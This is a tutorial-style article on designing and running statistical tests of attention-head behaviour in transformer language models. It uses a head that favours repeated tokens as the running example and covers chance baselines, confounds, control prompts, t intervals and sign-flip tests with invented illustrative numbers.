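# How to test statistically what attention heads attend to

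## Attention patterns and the parts of a statistical test

An attention head is one of the parallel units inside each layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. For every position in a text, the head computes how much that position draws on each other position, producing a grid of weights between 0 and 1. Researchers read these grids as signs of what a head does. Some heads put most of their weight on the previous word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which put most of their weight on the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

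Claims about what an attention head attends to often start from a picture of its attention on one sentence. The same head may show nothing similar on the next hundred sentences, and a researcher with many heads to choose from will find a striking picture somewhere. A statistical test instead uses a number for each text and a rule for judging whether those numbers could easily have arisen without the supposed pattern. The running example here is the claim that a head attends more to tokens that occur more than once.

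### From tokens to attention weights

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 8% of words split into several tokens in the English data that Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used in *What Does BERT Look At?*. They studied BERT, an early transformer from Google whose base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads. Every token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer updates these vectors with information that its heads carry from other positions.

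Inside a head, learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To measure how much position *i* (the query position) draws on position *j* (the key position), the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* and the key at *j*, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. It then divides the result by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) shows that if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of the dot product equals the number of entries, and the division brings it back to 1.

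The result is a score, which can be any number. A function called the softmax converts the scores at one query position into attention weights. With *t* visible positions and scores s₁ to sₜ, the weight on position *j* is

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₜ)).

The weights are never negative and sum to 1. The head's output at position *i* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Because the total is fixed, a head that attends more to one token must attend less to another, and it must always attend to something.

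Models that generate text from left to right also apply a causal mask. At each position, the mask replaces the score of every later token with minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so later tokens get no weight. BERT has no causal mask, so its heads can attend to tokens anywhere in the text.

For the four tokens "the dog the cat", a head might have the query (2, 0, 1, 1) at position 3 (the second "the"), and the keys (1, 3, 2, 0) for the first "the", (0, 1, 1, −1) for "dog", (1, 0, 0, 0) for the second "the" and (2, 1, 1, 1) for "cat". The dot products of the query with these keys are 4, 0, 2 and 6. The head divides them by 2, the square root of the number of entries in each vector, to get scores of 2, 0, 1 and 3. The mask removes the last score because "cat" comes after position 3. The exponentials of the other three scores are 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum,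 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Without the mask, "cat" would get 64% of the weight.

With suitable queries at the other positions, the full attention matrix might look like this:

| Query position | 1 "the" | 2 "dog" | 3 "the" | 4 "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 "the" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 "dog" | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 "the" | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 4 "cat" | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

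Each row sums to 1, and the mask sets every entry above the diagonal to zero. The first row is the same for every head and every text, because the first token can only attend to itself.

### Target set, attention share and chance level

The target set is the set of key positions that a head should favour if a claim about it is true. The attention share is the sum of the attention weights on these positions. If the claim is that "cat" attends to tokens that occur twice, the target set at position 4 is positions 1 and 3, and the attention share is 0.20 + 0.53 = 0.73.

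Whether 0.73 is a large share depends on the chance level, which is the share expected from a head with no preference for the target set. The simplest chance level assumes uniform attention, where each of the *t* tokens visible from position *t* gets 1/*t*. At position 4 each token would get 0.25, so two target tokens would get 0.50. A share of 0.10 on a single token would be well below the uniform level at position 4 but ten times the uniform level at position 100. Raw weights from different positions are therefore comparable only after adjusting for the chance level.

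Clark and colleagues used this arithmetic on BERT. Most of their texts were 128 tokens long and contained a special separator token twice, so uniform attention would put about 2/128, or 1/64, on the separators. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separators, which is so far from uniform that no refined test is needed to see it.

The target set can also change with the query position. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured attention to the previous token by averaging the weight from each position to the one before it, starting at position 2. In the small matrix above, these three weights are 0.73, 0.09 and 0.53, with a mean of 0.45. Uniform attention would give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, with a mean of 0.36.

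Uniform attention is only one way to define "no preference", and often a poor one. At position 3 of the example, the earlier copy of "the" gets 0.67 of the attention, against a uniform level of 0.33. The head may favour repeated tokens, or it may favour the first token whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. An attention sink would also explain why "dog", which repeats no earlier token, gives most of its weight to position 1. This one matrix isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

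### The parts of a test

Suppose a researcher collects 64 prompts, a prompt being any text that one feeds to a model. Each has five tokens, and the last repeats exactly one earlier token. The query position is the last one, the target set is the earlier copy, and the uniform chance level is 1/5 = 0.20. For one head the average attention share comes out at 0.26. The difference from chance is 0.06 on average, and it varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.20. (The numbers are invented.)

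The **null hypothesis** is the assumption under test, usually that an effect is zero. Here, the null hypothesis is that the head's average share over all prompts of this kind equals 0.20. The share could still be 0.05 on one prompt and 0.60 on another, as long as the deviations from 0.20 average to zero.

To get a **p-value**, the researcher first computes a test statistic, which measures how far the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts. A common choice is the mean difference divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Here the standard error is 0.20/8 = 0.025, and the statistic is 0.06/0.025 = 2.4. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least this extreme if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the calculation were true. It is about 0.016 here, counting deviations in both directions.

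Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, insist that a p-value tests the whole set of assumptions at once, including that nobody chose the analysis for its result. A p-value of 0.016 may arise because the head favours repeated tokens, because the 64 prompts were near copies of each other, or because the researcher tried many heads and reported the best one. It does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1.6% chance of being true, since the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals and found such misreadings in all groups.

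The **effect size** is the size of the difference, here 0.06, or six percentage points of the head's attention. A small p-value doesn't imply a large effect. With 10,000 prompts and the same spread, a difference of 0.005 would have a p-value of about 0.01, but giving half a percentage point more attention to repeated tokens would hardly make the head a "repeated-token head".

A **confidence interval** gives the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which in the example runs from 0.011 to 0.109. Any value inside that range, if tested in place of zero, would have a p-value above 0.05. The 95% describes the procedure, which over many valid studies would produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. For this head the interval is more useful than the p-value, because it shows that the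 data fit a preference of 1 percentage point about as well as a preference of 11 percentage points.

Intervals also guard against concluding that two heads differ because one has a significant result and the other does not. That conclusion requires a test of the difference between the heads. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials that both find a difference of exactly 3, one with a standard error of 2 and the other with 1. The p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, although the results agree perfectly.

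A **false positive** is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. A researcher who rejects whenever the p-value is at or below 0.05 will, over many tests, reject about 5% of true null hypotheses. If none of BERT's 144 heads preferred repeated tokens, testing each head would still produce about seven false positives.

**Power** is the probability that a test will reject the null hypothesis when an effect of a stated size exists. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning comparisons between models, and it carries over to differences in attention share. For 80% power at the 0.05 cut-off, the number of prompts must be at least

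n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (effect size)².

With a standard deviation of 0.20 and an effect of 0.06, the formula gives 88 prompts. The researcher with 64 prompts had a power of about 67%, so roughly one such study in three would miss a real effect of that size. Halving the effect to 0.03 quadruples the requirement, to about 350. The formula relies on a normal approximation that works for large samples but can be inaccurate with a handful of prompts. At any sample size, a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few prompts.

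### What is random when the model is deterministic

All of these definitions refer to what would happen over many samples, but there seems to be nothing to sample in a trained model. The same prompt gives the same attention matrix each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. A chatbot picks its next word partly by chance, but only after the heads have processed the text so far.

The randomness comes from the choice of prompts. Miller, who works at Anthropic, makes this argument for benchmarks, the sets of questions that developers use to score models. He treats the questions as draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. An average score is then uncertain both because other questions could have been drawn and because the model's answer to a given question can vary from run to run. Scoring the model by the probabilities it assigns to possible answers removes the run-to-run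 variation, so only the draw of questions adds uncertainty. The same is true of attention weights, which don't vary between runs on the same prompt. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, likewise treats the score on a fixed set of items as a noisy estimate of a population quantity.

A test therefore supports conclusions about the population from which the prompts came. Clark and colleagues took 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia, so their averages describe BERT on text like English Wikipedia and may not hold for computer code. The population is harder to name when a researcher invents the prompts. At best, it is all the prompts that the researcher might have written by the same method. Greenland and colleagues point out that even "non-parametric" tests assume random sampling or random assignment. Random assignment avoids the problem of naming a population.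 If a coin toss decides which of two words to repeat in each prompt, the toss supplies the randomness, and the test is valid for those prompts without any claim about a wider population.

The draws must also be independent, or the analysis must allow for their dependence. Five query positions in each of 64 prompts do not make 320 independent observations, because positions in one prompt share their words and their context. Prompts from one template have the same problem. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

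A claim about models in general requires testing more than one trained model, because a single model is a sample of one however many prompts the researcher uses. Models with the same design and training data still differ if training starts from different random numbers (a different seed). To see which findings carry over between seeds, Trott examined nine seeds in each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same point in training in all of them, after roughly 2 billion tokens. The layer in which they appeared varied much more, and in the smallest model it was sometimes layer 3 and sometimes layer 4. The claim that Pythia models develop previous-token heads thus has some support across models, while the claim that the head in layer 3 attends to the previous token may hold for only one training run.

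Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared whole attention matrices. They trained small language models up to 50 times with different seeds. For each head in one model, they searched the same layer of every other model for the head with the most similar matrices over 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth, where 1 means that the patterns match exactly. Even 0.70 probably overstates the similarity, because the procedure always picks the best match. Two unrelated heads would also score above zero, since no attention weight is negative and the first row is always the same. Agreement fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so very short prompts may make heads look more alike across models than they are on ordinary text.

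Few studies can train 50 models, but some can use publicly released ones. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports attention patterns found mainly in two Pythia models and, in its appendix, repeats the analysis on the nine public seeds of the smaller one. When both seeds and texts vary, the standard error has to reflect both. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides a procedure for this, the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for both the randomness in training and the limited test data.

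### The choices every test must state

A reader can check a claim about attention only if the researcher has said which head it concerns, at which query positions, with which target set, compared with what, and over which prompts. Two of the measurements above fill in these entries quite differently:

| Choice | Clark and colleagues on separators | Trott on previous tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | All 144 in one model | Every head in 36 models |
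| Query positions | All | All from the second onward |
| Target set | The separator tokens | The token just before |
| Compared with | Uniform attention, about 1/64 | No baseline |
| Prompts | 1,000 Wikipedia segments | Sentences from ten English stories |

Trott deliberately left out a baseline because he thought any particular choice would be arbitrary, and he didn't need one to track the same quantity through training. But a claim that a head *prefers* something requires a baseline. Uniform attention is the simplest, but a head that always attends heavily to the first token can exceed it without responding to repetition. A control prompt that matches the test prompt in everything except the repetition addresses this problem directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes another comparison, with networks whose weights are random.

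## Turning "attends more to repeated tokens" into a testable hypothesis

The claim that a head attends more to repeated tokens is ambiguous about which token attends and which receives the attention. It has at least three possible meanings, and a head can fit one while contradicting the other two.

### Three readings of the claim

Let A(i, j) be the attention weight from query position *i* to key position *j*, and let xᵢ be the token at position *i*.

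The **duplicate-token reading** is that a repeated token attends to its own earlier copy. The attention share at position *i* is then

D(i) = sum of A(i, j) over all j < i with xⱼ = xᵢ.

The **induction reading** is that a repeated token attends to whatever followed its earlier copy. This would help a model predict that the same token will follow again. The target set moves one place to the right:

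F(i) = sum of A(i, j + 1) over all j < i − 1 with xⱼ = xᵢ.

The **received-attention reading** is that tokens occurring more than once get more attention from all later positions, whatever token is at the query position:

R(i) = sum of A(i, j) over all j < i for which xⱼ occurs at least twice before position i.

The words "before position i" matter in a model with a causal mask because the head can't attend to later positions. A token whose second copy comes later in the text does not yet count as repeated.

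All three formulas compare tokens, not words. In many models, "Anna" at the start of a text and "Anna" after a space are different tokens, so a researcher has to check the token IDs before treating two words as copies.

Take the sentence "Then Anna met Ben and Anna left", with one token per word, and suppose that a head has these (invented) weights at the last two positions:

| Query position | Then | Anna | met | Ben | and | Anna | left |
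|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 "Anna" | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 7 "left" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The head gives 0.55 of its attention from the second "Anna" to the first, compared with 1/6 (0.17) under uniform attention, so the duplicate-token reading looks right. It gives only 0.05 to "met", the token after the first "Anna", so the induction reading looks wrong. If these two weights were swapped, both conclusions would reverse. The two copies of "Anna" together get 0.10 of the attention from "left", compared with 2/7 (0.29) under uniform attention, so the head avoids repeated tokens on the received-attention reading.

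Trained models contain heads of both kinds. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences that first mention Mary and John together and then break off after "John gave a drink to". At the second "John", some of the heads that mattered for the answer attended to the first "John", and others attended to the token right after it. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) re-examined one of the heads that attended to the first "John", head 0 in layer 3 (counting from 0), and also found that it detects the repeated "John" and attends to the earlier one.

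*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured both patterns for individual heads of Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, on passages from novels. It reports each result as a lift, which is the attention on a key divided by the head's average attention to keys at the same distance. A lift of 1 means no preference. One head in layer 18 had a lift of 20.7 on the token after an earlier copy, but only 0.6 on the copy itself. A head in layer 15 had a lift of 2.1 on the token after the copy and 16.3 on the copy. Testing only the duplicate-token reading would suggest that the layer 18 head slightly avoids repetition, and would miss its strong response to the token after the copy.

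### Patterns that look like a preference for repetition

**Position.** Suppose that a head has no preferences and spreads its attention evenly over the visible tokens of a ten-token text. Position 1 gives itself a weight of 1, position 2 gives 1/2 to each of the first two positions, and so on, until position 10 gives 1/10 to every position. The first token is visible from all ten positions and receives

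1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.93.

The last token receives 0.1, all of it from itself. In general, position *j* receives 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/10:

| Key position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total received | 2.93 | 1.93 | 1.43 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Average per query position that can see it | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

If a word occurs at positions 2 and 7, its first copy receives four times as much attention as its second. A researcher who compared first copies with the rest of the text would wrongly conclude that the head favours them, when it has no preference. As the bottom row shows, early tokens still receive higher averages when one averages over only the query positions that can attend to each token, because early query positions divide their attention among fewer tokens. The comparison is fair only if one subtracts the uniform weight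 1/i at each query position before averaging, or compares keys from the same query position.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that longer stretches of natural text contain more repeated pairs of adjacent tokens. Repeats are therefore more likely at late positions, where uniform attention also gives each token less weight.

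Uniform attention is the mildest case of position bias. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that, in a model with a causal mask and no other information about position, the influence of the earliest tokens grows with depth regardless of their meaning. The theorem concerns influence accumulated over many layers, not the weights of one head. For one head, the obvious danger is an attention sink at the first token, so the earlier copy of a repeated token should never be the first token of a prompt.

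Many heads attend mostly to nearby tokens. Leaving out attention sinks, Oskin found that 8.1% of the attention in Mistral-7B went to the previous token, while the 48 tokens from 17 to 64 places back together received 12.7%, or about 0.26% each. At those rates, a copy one place back would get some thirty times as much attention as a copy forty places back, even if no head responded to repetition.

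In the sentence about Anna, distance alone can make the repeated token seem to receive more attention. A head that always attends to the previous token will give nearly all its attention from "left" to the second "Anna", so R(7) will be close to 1. From the second "Anna", the same head attends to "and", so D(6) and F(6) are close to 0. Distance can also hide a real effect. If a head gives 0.4% of its attention to an average token 30 places back and 1.2% to a copy at that distance, the copy gets three times the average for its distance but still less than an average neighbouring token. Dividing by the average at the same distance, as Oskin did, recovers the factor of three.

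**Word frequency.** The tokens that recur in ordinary English passages are mostly function words and punctuation. "The" and the comma may each occur ten times on a page where most nouns occur once, so a head that attends mostly to commas will seem to favour repeated tokens. In Mistral-7B, function tokens at least 65 places back received 17.3% of the non-sink attention, almost as much as content words at that distance (18.4%). BERT's separators are an extreme example because most texts contained two of them. Clark and colleagues measured heavy attention to these separators, which the received-attention formula would count as a very large preference for repetition.

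One remedy is to compare a head's attention in a text with its average attention between the same tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures how much attention a head gives, on average over a large collection of texts, from one token in the vocabulary to another. It then predicts the weights in a new text by rescaling the averages for that text's tokens to sum to 1. If a text contained three tokens with averages of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the predicted weights would be 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. An observed weight of 0.45 on the last token would exceed the prediction by 0.20, and that excess must come from something about this text.

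This baseline suits the received-attention reading better than the duplicate-token reading. The average attention from "Anna" to "Anna" includes attention to the current token and to any earlier copies. If a head always attends to earlier copies, its baseline already includes that attention, so its deviation from the baseline could be small. The simple rescaling also assumes that no word occurs twice in a text, and Adler and colleagues derive a separate version for repeated words.

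**The number of copies.** Under uniform attention, a target set with three positions gets three times the share of a set with one. A researcher can add up the weights on all copies or average them, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) gave models prompts that began with 3 to 30 copies of a noun and ended in a new clause, such as "The word I keep thinking about is". Wang measured attention from the end of that clause to the copies in the last layer, averaged over heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, attention per copy fell by about 70% between 3 and 30 copies, while total attention to the copies rose from 0.11 to 0.47.

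Wang treats the rising total as a separate finding because a fixed amount of attention divided among more copies would not grow, but the total would also rise under uniform attention. If every word in the clause is one token, the prompt has eight tokens besides the copies. Uniform attention would then give the copies 3/11, or 0.27, in the short prompt and 30/38, or 0.79, in the long one. The observed totals are below both values, and the larger number of copies would produce most of the increase anyway.

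The easiest solution is to use exactly one earlier copy in every prompt. This also avoids long runs of the same token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such runs activate the same neurons as the first token of a text and so trigger the attention-sink mechanism.

**Attention to the current token.** Every token is identical to itself, so a target set of "all visible tokens identical to the current one" includes the query position, and any head that attends to its own position will pass the test. The error would be large in Mistral-7B, where the current token received 7.2% of the non-sink attention and earlier copies received 1.5%. The condition j < i in the formula for D(i) prevents this error.

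Attention weights must sum to 1, so the weight on an earlier copy can also rise only because the head attends less to its own position. Suppose a head at position 6 gives 0.50 to its own position and 0.10 to each of the five earlier ones. In a second prompt, where the token at position 6 is a repeat, the head gives 0.20 to its own position and 0.16 to each earlier one. The weight on the earlier copy has risen by 0.06, but so has the weight on every other earlier token. Dividing each earlier weight by 1 − A(i, i), the total weight on earlier positions, gives 0.20 in both prompts, so the head does not prefer the copy to other earlier tokens. This check is also useful for heads with mixed behaviour, such as head 10 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that this head attends strongly to the current token, and also to the earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated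 name.

### Natural text with statistical adjustment

Researchers can use ordinary text and adjust for these confounds afterwards. In a matched analysis, the researcher pairs each earlier copy of the current token with a different token from the same passage that is about as far away and about as common. The estimate is the average difference in attention within these pairs.

A regression uses all the keys at once. In its simplest form,

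attention weight = passage effect + β × copy + γ × log(distance) + δ × log(frequency) + error,

where "copy" is 1 if the key is an earlier copy of the query token and 0 otherwise. The passage effect is a separate constant for each passage (or each prompt), which absorbs anything that raises or lowers all the weights in it. The coefficient β is the extra attention that a copy gets compared with a non-copy at the same distance, of the same frequency and in the same passage. The researcher can add terms for query position or leave out the current token. The standard errors must treat the passage as the unit.

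Wang used this kind of regression for a different outcome, the drop in a noun's predicted probability as the noun is repeated. The regression included word frequency, word category and separate constants for each model and each closing clause, with standard errors grouped by noun. More frequent nouns had reliably smaller drops, but frequency explained only 0.3% of the variation, while the model and the clause explained 18.6%. A regression can therefore show that a plausible confound has little effect. Frequency may matter much more for attention weights, because common function words receive so much attention.

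Natural text also shows how large the effect is on a model's normal input. Earlier copies received only 1.5% of the non-sink attention across all heads of Mistral-7B, but 29% in the layer 15 head with a lift of 16.3. Constructed prompts can't supply these figures, because the researcher decides how much repetition they contain.

The design's weakness is that it adjusts only for what the researcher has measured. Words recur in a passage because the passage is about them. If a novel names a sergeant twice in one scene, the earlier mention is both a copy and a relevant piece of the story, and matching on distance and frequency leaves the effect of that relevance in the estimate. Oskin found evidence that some heads respond to this relevance. He compared 16 heads that read from earlier copies of the current token with a simple rule that picks the copy whose preceding tokens best match those before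 the current token. When the heads led to the right prediction and the rule did not, the copy they read from usually shared no preceding token with the current text. It typically came from the same scene or referred to the same person.

The sign of β may also depend on how many repeated phrases the text contains. Averaged over all heads, the lift on an earlier copy was 1.72 when only the token itself matched, and 3.80 when the token before it matched too. In the layer 18 head described above, the lift rose from 0.6 to 5.6, so this head attends less than expected to earlier copies of isolated words and more than expected to earlier copies inside repeated phrases. The same regression could therefore give a negative β on a novel and a positive one on a contract full of stock phrases.

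A large number of position pairs can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Oskin's comparison of lifts in Mistral-7B covers 192 million pairs of query and key positions, but they all come from 100 passages in four novels, so the comparison provides little information about how much lifts vary between books.

### Control prompts

The alternative is to build the comparison into the prompts. The researcher writes a prompt with one repeated token, then makes a control prompt by replacing the earlier copy with a different token of similar frequency at the same position:

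- Test prompt: "Then Anna met Ben and Anna left"
- Control prompt: "Then Clara met Ben and Anna left"

The measurement is the weight from position 6 to position 2 in the test prompt minus the same weight in the control prompt. Both prompts have the same query token, key position, distance and number of target positions, so none of these can produce a difference. For the induction reading, the researcher would instead compare the weights from position 6 to position 3, where both prompts have "met". The replacement must have as many tokens as the original, or everything after it will shift. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, places and objects for a similar reason. Their control prompts replaced all the names in a sentence with three unrelated ones, which removed the repetition but changed several tokens at once. They used these prompts mainly to intervene on the model, but for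 a test of attention, changing only the earlier copy makes the result easier to interpret.

Similar frequency doesn't guarantee that "Anna" and "Clara" attract equal attention. A head might favour "Anna" as a key for reasons that have nothing to do with repetition. Swapping the names reveals this. Suppose that the weights from position 6 to position 2 (again invented) are as follows:

| Name at position 2 | "Anna" at position 6 | "Clara" at position 6 |
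|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Clara | 0.25 | 0.35 |

With "Anna" at position 6, repetition seems to add 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. With "Clara" there, it seems to add 0.35 − 0.35 = 0. The average, 0.10, is the effect of repetition, and the rest comes from the head's preference for "Anna" as a key. A researcher can run all four prompts and take this average, or toss a coin for each sentence to decide which of the two names goes into position 6. If the head responded to each name separately and not to the match between them, the difference would be 0.10 or −0.10, depending on the toss. The sign of every difference would then be random, which allows an exact test on few prompts.

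*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) applies such a contrast to sentences that name one item twice. It examines heads of the open model Llama 2 7B that other researchers had already identified as induction heads using a different task, so the heads were not chosen for their behaviour on these sentences. The heads attended strongly to the repeated item in the critical prompts but not in the control prompts.

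A difference between test and control prompts shows that changing the earlier token changed the head's attention, but not that the head itself compares tokens. The control sentence has three people instead of two, and "Anna" appears without an introduction. A head that tracks who is already in the story could respond to those changes.

How far the effect of the replacement spreads depends on the layer. In the first layer (layer 0), each vector depends only on its own token and position. Replacing the first "Anna" leaves the query at position 6 and all the other keys unchanged, so any difference in the scores comes from the key at position 2. From the second layer on, every vector after position 2 can carry information about the replacement. The vector at "met" may now encode that Clara did the meeting, and the query at position 6 may contain a signal from an earlier head that "Anna" is new,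 so a head in layer 3 may only be passing on what a head in layer 0 detected.

Extra control prompts can rule out some of these explanations. Wang replaced a block of 30 identical nouns with random nouns, with 30 copies of "table", or with nouns related in meaning, to find out which property of the block raised the noun's predicted probability. In all four models tested, the first two replacements pushed the probability below about 0.1%. Related nouns raised it to 1–3%, still below the 4–26% from exact repetition. Wang measured predictions, but the same replacements would work for attention. If a head attended to "Annie" as much as to the first "Anna" it replaced, the head's attention would not depend on exact repetition.

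A result on control prompts may also not hold for ordinary text. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares the heads involved when a model starts repeating itself after a natural prompt with those involved when a constructed prompt demonstrates the repetition. Some heads contribute in both cases, but the pattern otherwise differs. A negative result on artificial prompts may not carry over either. The head in layer 0 that Wang and colleagues saw attending to repeated names did not stand out when they tested it on random tokens.

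Control prompts are the better first test of whether a head responds to repetition, because they remove the largest confounds without relying on a regression to model them correctly. Natural text can then show how often the response occurs and how much attention it accounts for. Researchers can also combine the two designs by taking real passages in which a word occurs twice and replacing its first occurrence. These passages are more typical of ordinary text than constructed prompts are, although some replacements will make them odd.

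### A hypothesis ready to test

The hypothesis below uses the duplicate-token reading and control prompts. It concerns head 0 in layer 3 of GPT-2 small, where earlier work gives a reason to expect an effect. The test sentences must be new, because Wang and colleagues identified the head with their own 15 templates.

> In head 0 of layer 3 of GPT-2 small, the average attention weight from the second name position to the first is larger when both positions hold the same name than when the first holds a different name of similar frequency.

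| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Head | Layer 3, head 0 of GPT-2 small, fixed before data collection |
| Query position | The second name position |
| Target set | The first name position, which is never the first token of the prompt |
| Compared with | A control prompt with a different name at the first name position and no other change |
| Prompts | Eight new sentences, each with its own pair of one-token names and no repeated phrases; a coin toss decides which name goes into the second position |
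| Measurement | Weight in the test prompt minus weight in the control prompt, giving one difference per sentence |
| Null hypothesis | The head responds to each name separately and not to whether they match, so each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative |
| Prediction | The mean of the eight differences is above zero |

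## Testing one head, then every head, on eight prompts

Suppose that a researcher runs the eight sentences through GPT-2 small. For head 0 in layer 3, the attention share on the first name in each test prompt, minus the share in its control prompt, comes out as follows (the numbers are invented and in percentage points):

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
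| Difference | 4.1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The mean is 2.43 and the standard deviation is 1.76, so the standard error is 1.76/√8 = 0.62. Dividing the mean by the standard error gives a t statistic of 3.9. The 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on each side of the mean, not the usual 1.96, because a standard deviation estimated from eight values is uncertain. The 2.36 comes from Student's t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of values. This t interval runs from 0.95 to 3.90.

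The calculation uses one difference per sentence rather than sixteen separate shares. Miller recommends the same for comparing two models on the same questions, because subtracting removes whatever makes a question easy or hard for both. If attention shares varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 10 points, treating the test and control prompts as unrelated groups would give a standard error of √(100/8 + 100/8) = 5 points, which is too large to detect a difference of 2.43 points.

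### The sign-flip test

The t interval is exact if the differences follow a normal distribution, but eight values are too few to check that. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) describes an alternative, the sign-flip test, which Ronald Fisher proposed in 1935. If repetition has no effect, the difference of 4.1 in the first sentence could just as easily have been −4.1. The same is true of the other seven differences, so there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations of signs. The test computes the mean for each combination and counts how many means are at least as large as the observed one.

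Only two of the 256 sign patterns give a mean at least as large as the observed 2.43. They are the observed pattern itself and the pattern with all eight differences positive, which gives 2.55. The next largest mean is 2.35, from making only the 0.8 negative. The p-value is therefore 2/256 = 0.008. This is a one-sided p-value, which is appropriate because the researcher predicted a positive mean before collecting any data. Counting large negative means as well would double it to 0.016.

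The test needs no formula for the shape of the distribution. If all 256 patterns are equally likely, the observed one has at most a 12/256 chance of being among the 12 most extreme. We reject at p ≤ 0.05 in exactly those cases, so the false positive rate is at most 4.7%.

Fisher, working without a computer, applied the test to 15 pairs of maize plants that Charles Darwin had measured, which gave 32,768 patterns. Each additional pair doubles the number. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses every pattern for up to 20 tasks, but 100,000 random patterns for 36. With random patterns, the count must include the observed pattern. Otherwise the p-value could be zero, and Hemerik points out that a valid p-value can't be zero.

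The test assumes that the differences are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, a difference of any given size is as likely to be positive as negative. Statisticians call the second assumption symmetry. The coin toss in the previous section's design guarantees symmetry by making every sign random under the null hypothesis. Without a coin toss, the researcher has to assume that the differences in the population of prompts are symmetric around zero.

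That assumption can fail badly. Suppose a head attends 1 point more to the repeated name in 90% of sentences and 9 points less in the other 10%, so its mean difference over all sentences is zero. The chance that eight random sentences all come from the 90% is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the test would then give a p-value of 1/256. It would be correct to conclude that the differences aren't symmetric around zero, but wrong to take the result as evidence of a positive average. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that a sign-flip test keeps its error rate at any sample size when the values are symmetric, but for skewed values the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

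The test also gives a confidence interval. The researcher subtracts a candidate value from all eight differences, runs a two-sided test on the results, and includes the candidate in the interval if the test does not reject it. For these data, the interval runs from 0.83 to 3.90, almost the same as the t interval.

### One extreme prompt

Suppose the sixth difference is 40 instead of 5.0. The mean rises from 2.43 to 6.8, but the t statistic falls from 3.9 to 1.4 because the standard error grows by a larger factor, from 0.62 to 4.77. The t interval becomes −4.5 to 18.1. The sign-flip p-value stays at 2/256, because making the −0.5 positive is still the only sign change that gives a mean larger than the observed one.

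The mean of 6.8 poorly describes the head on a typical sentence, since seven of the eight differences are below it. The median is a better description, and it is 2.4 with or without the extreme value. The t interval includes zero because a population that produces values like 40 might also produce values like −40, and eight prompts can't show how often. The sign-flip test relies on seven of the eight differences being positive and the only negative one being the smallest in absolute value. It gives good evidence that the effect is positive but almost none about its size. Its confidence interval, from 0.8 to 21.0, excludes zero but is wide.

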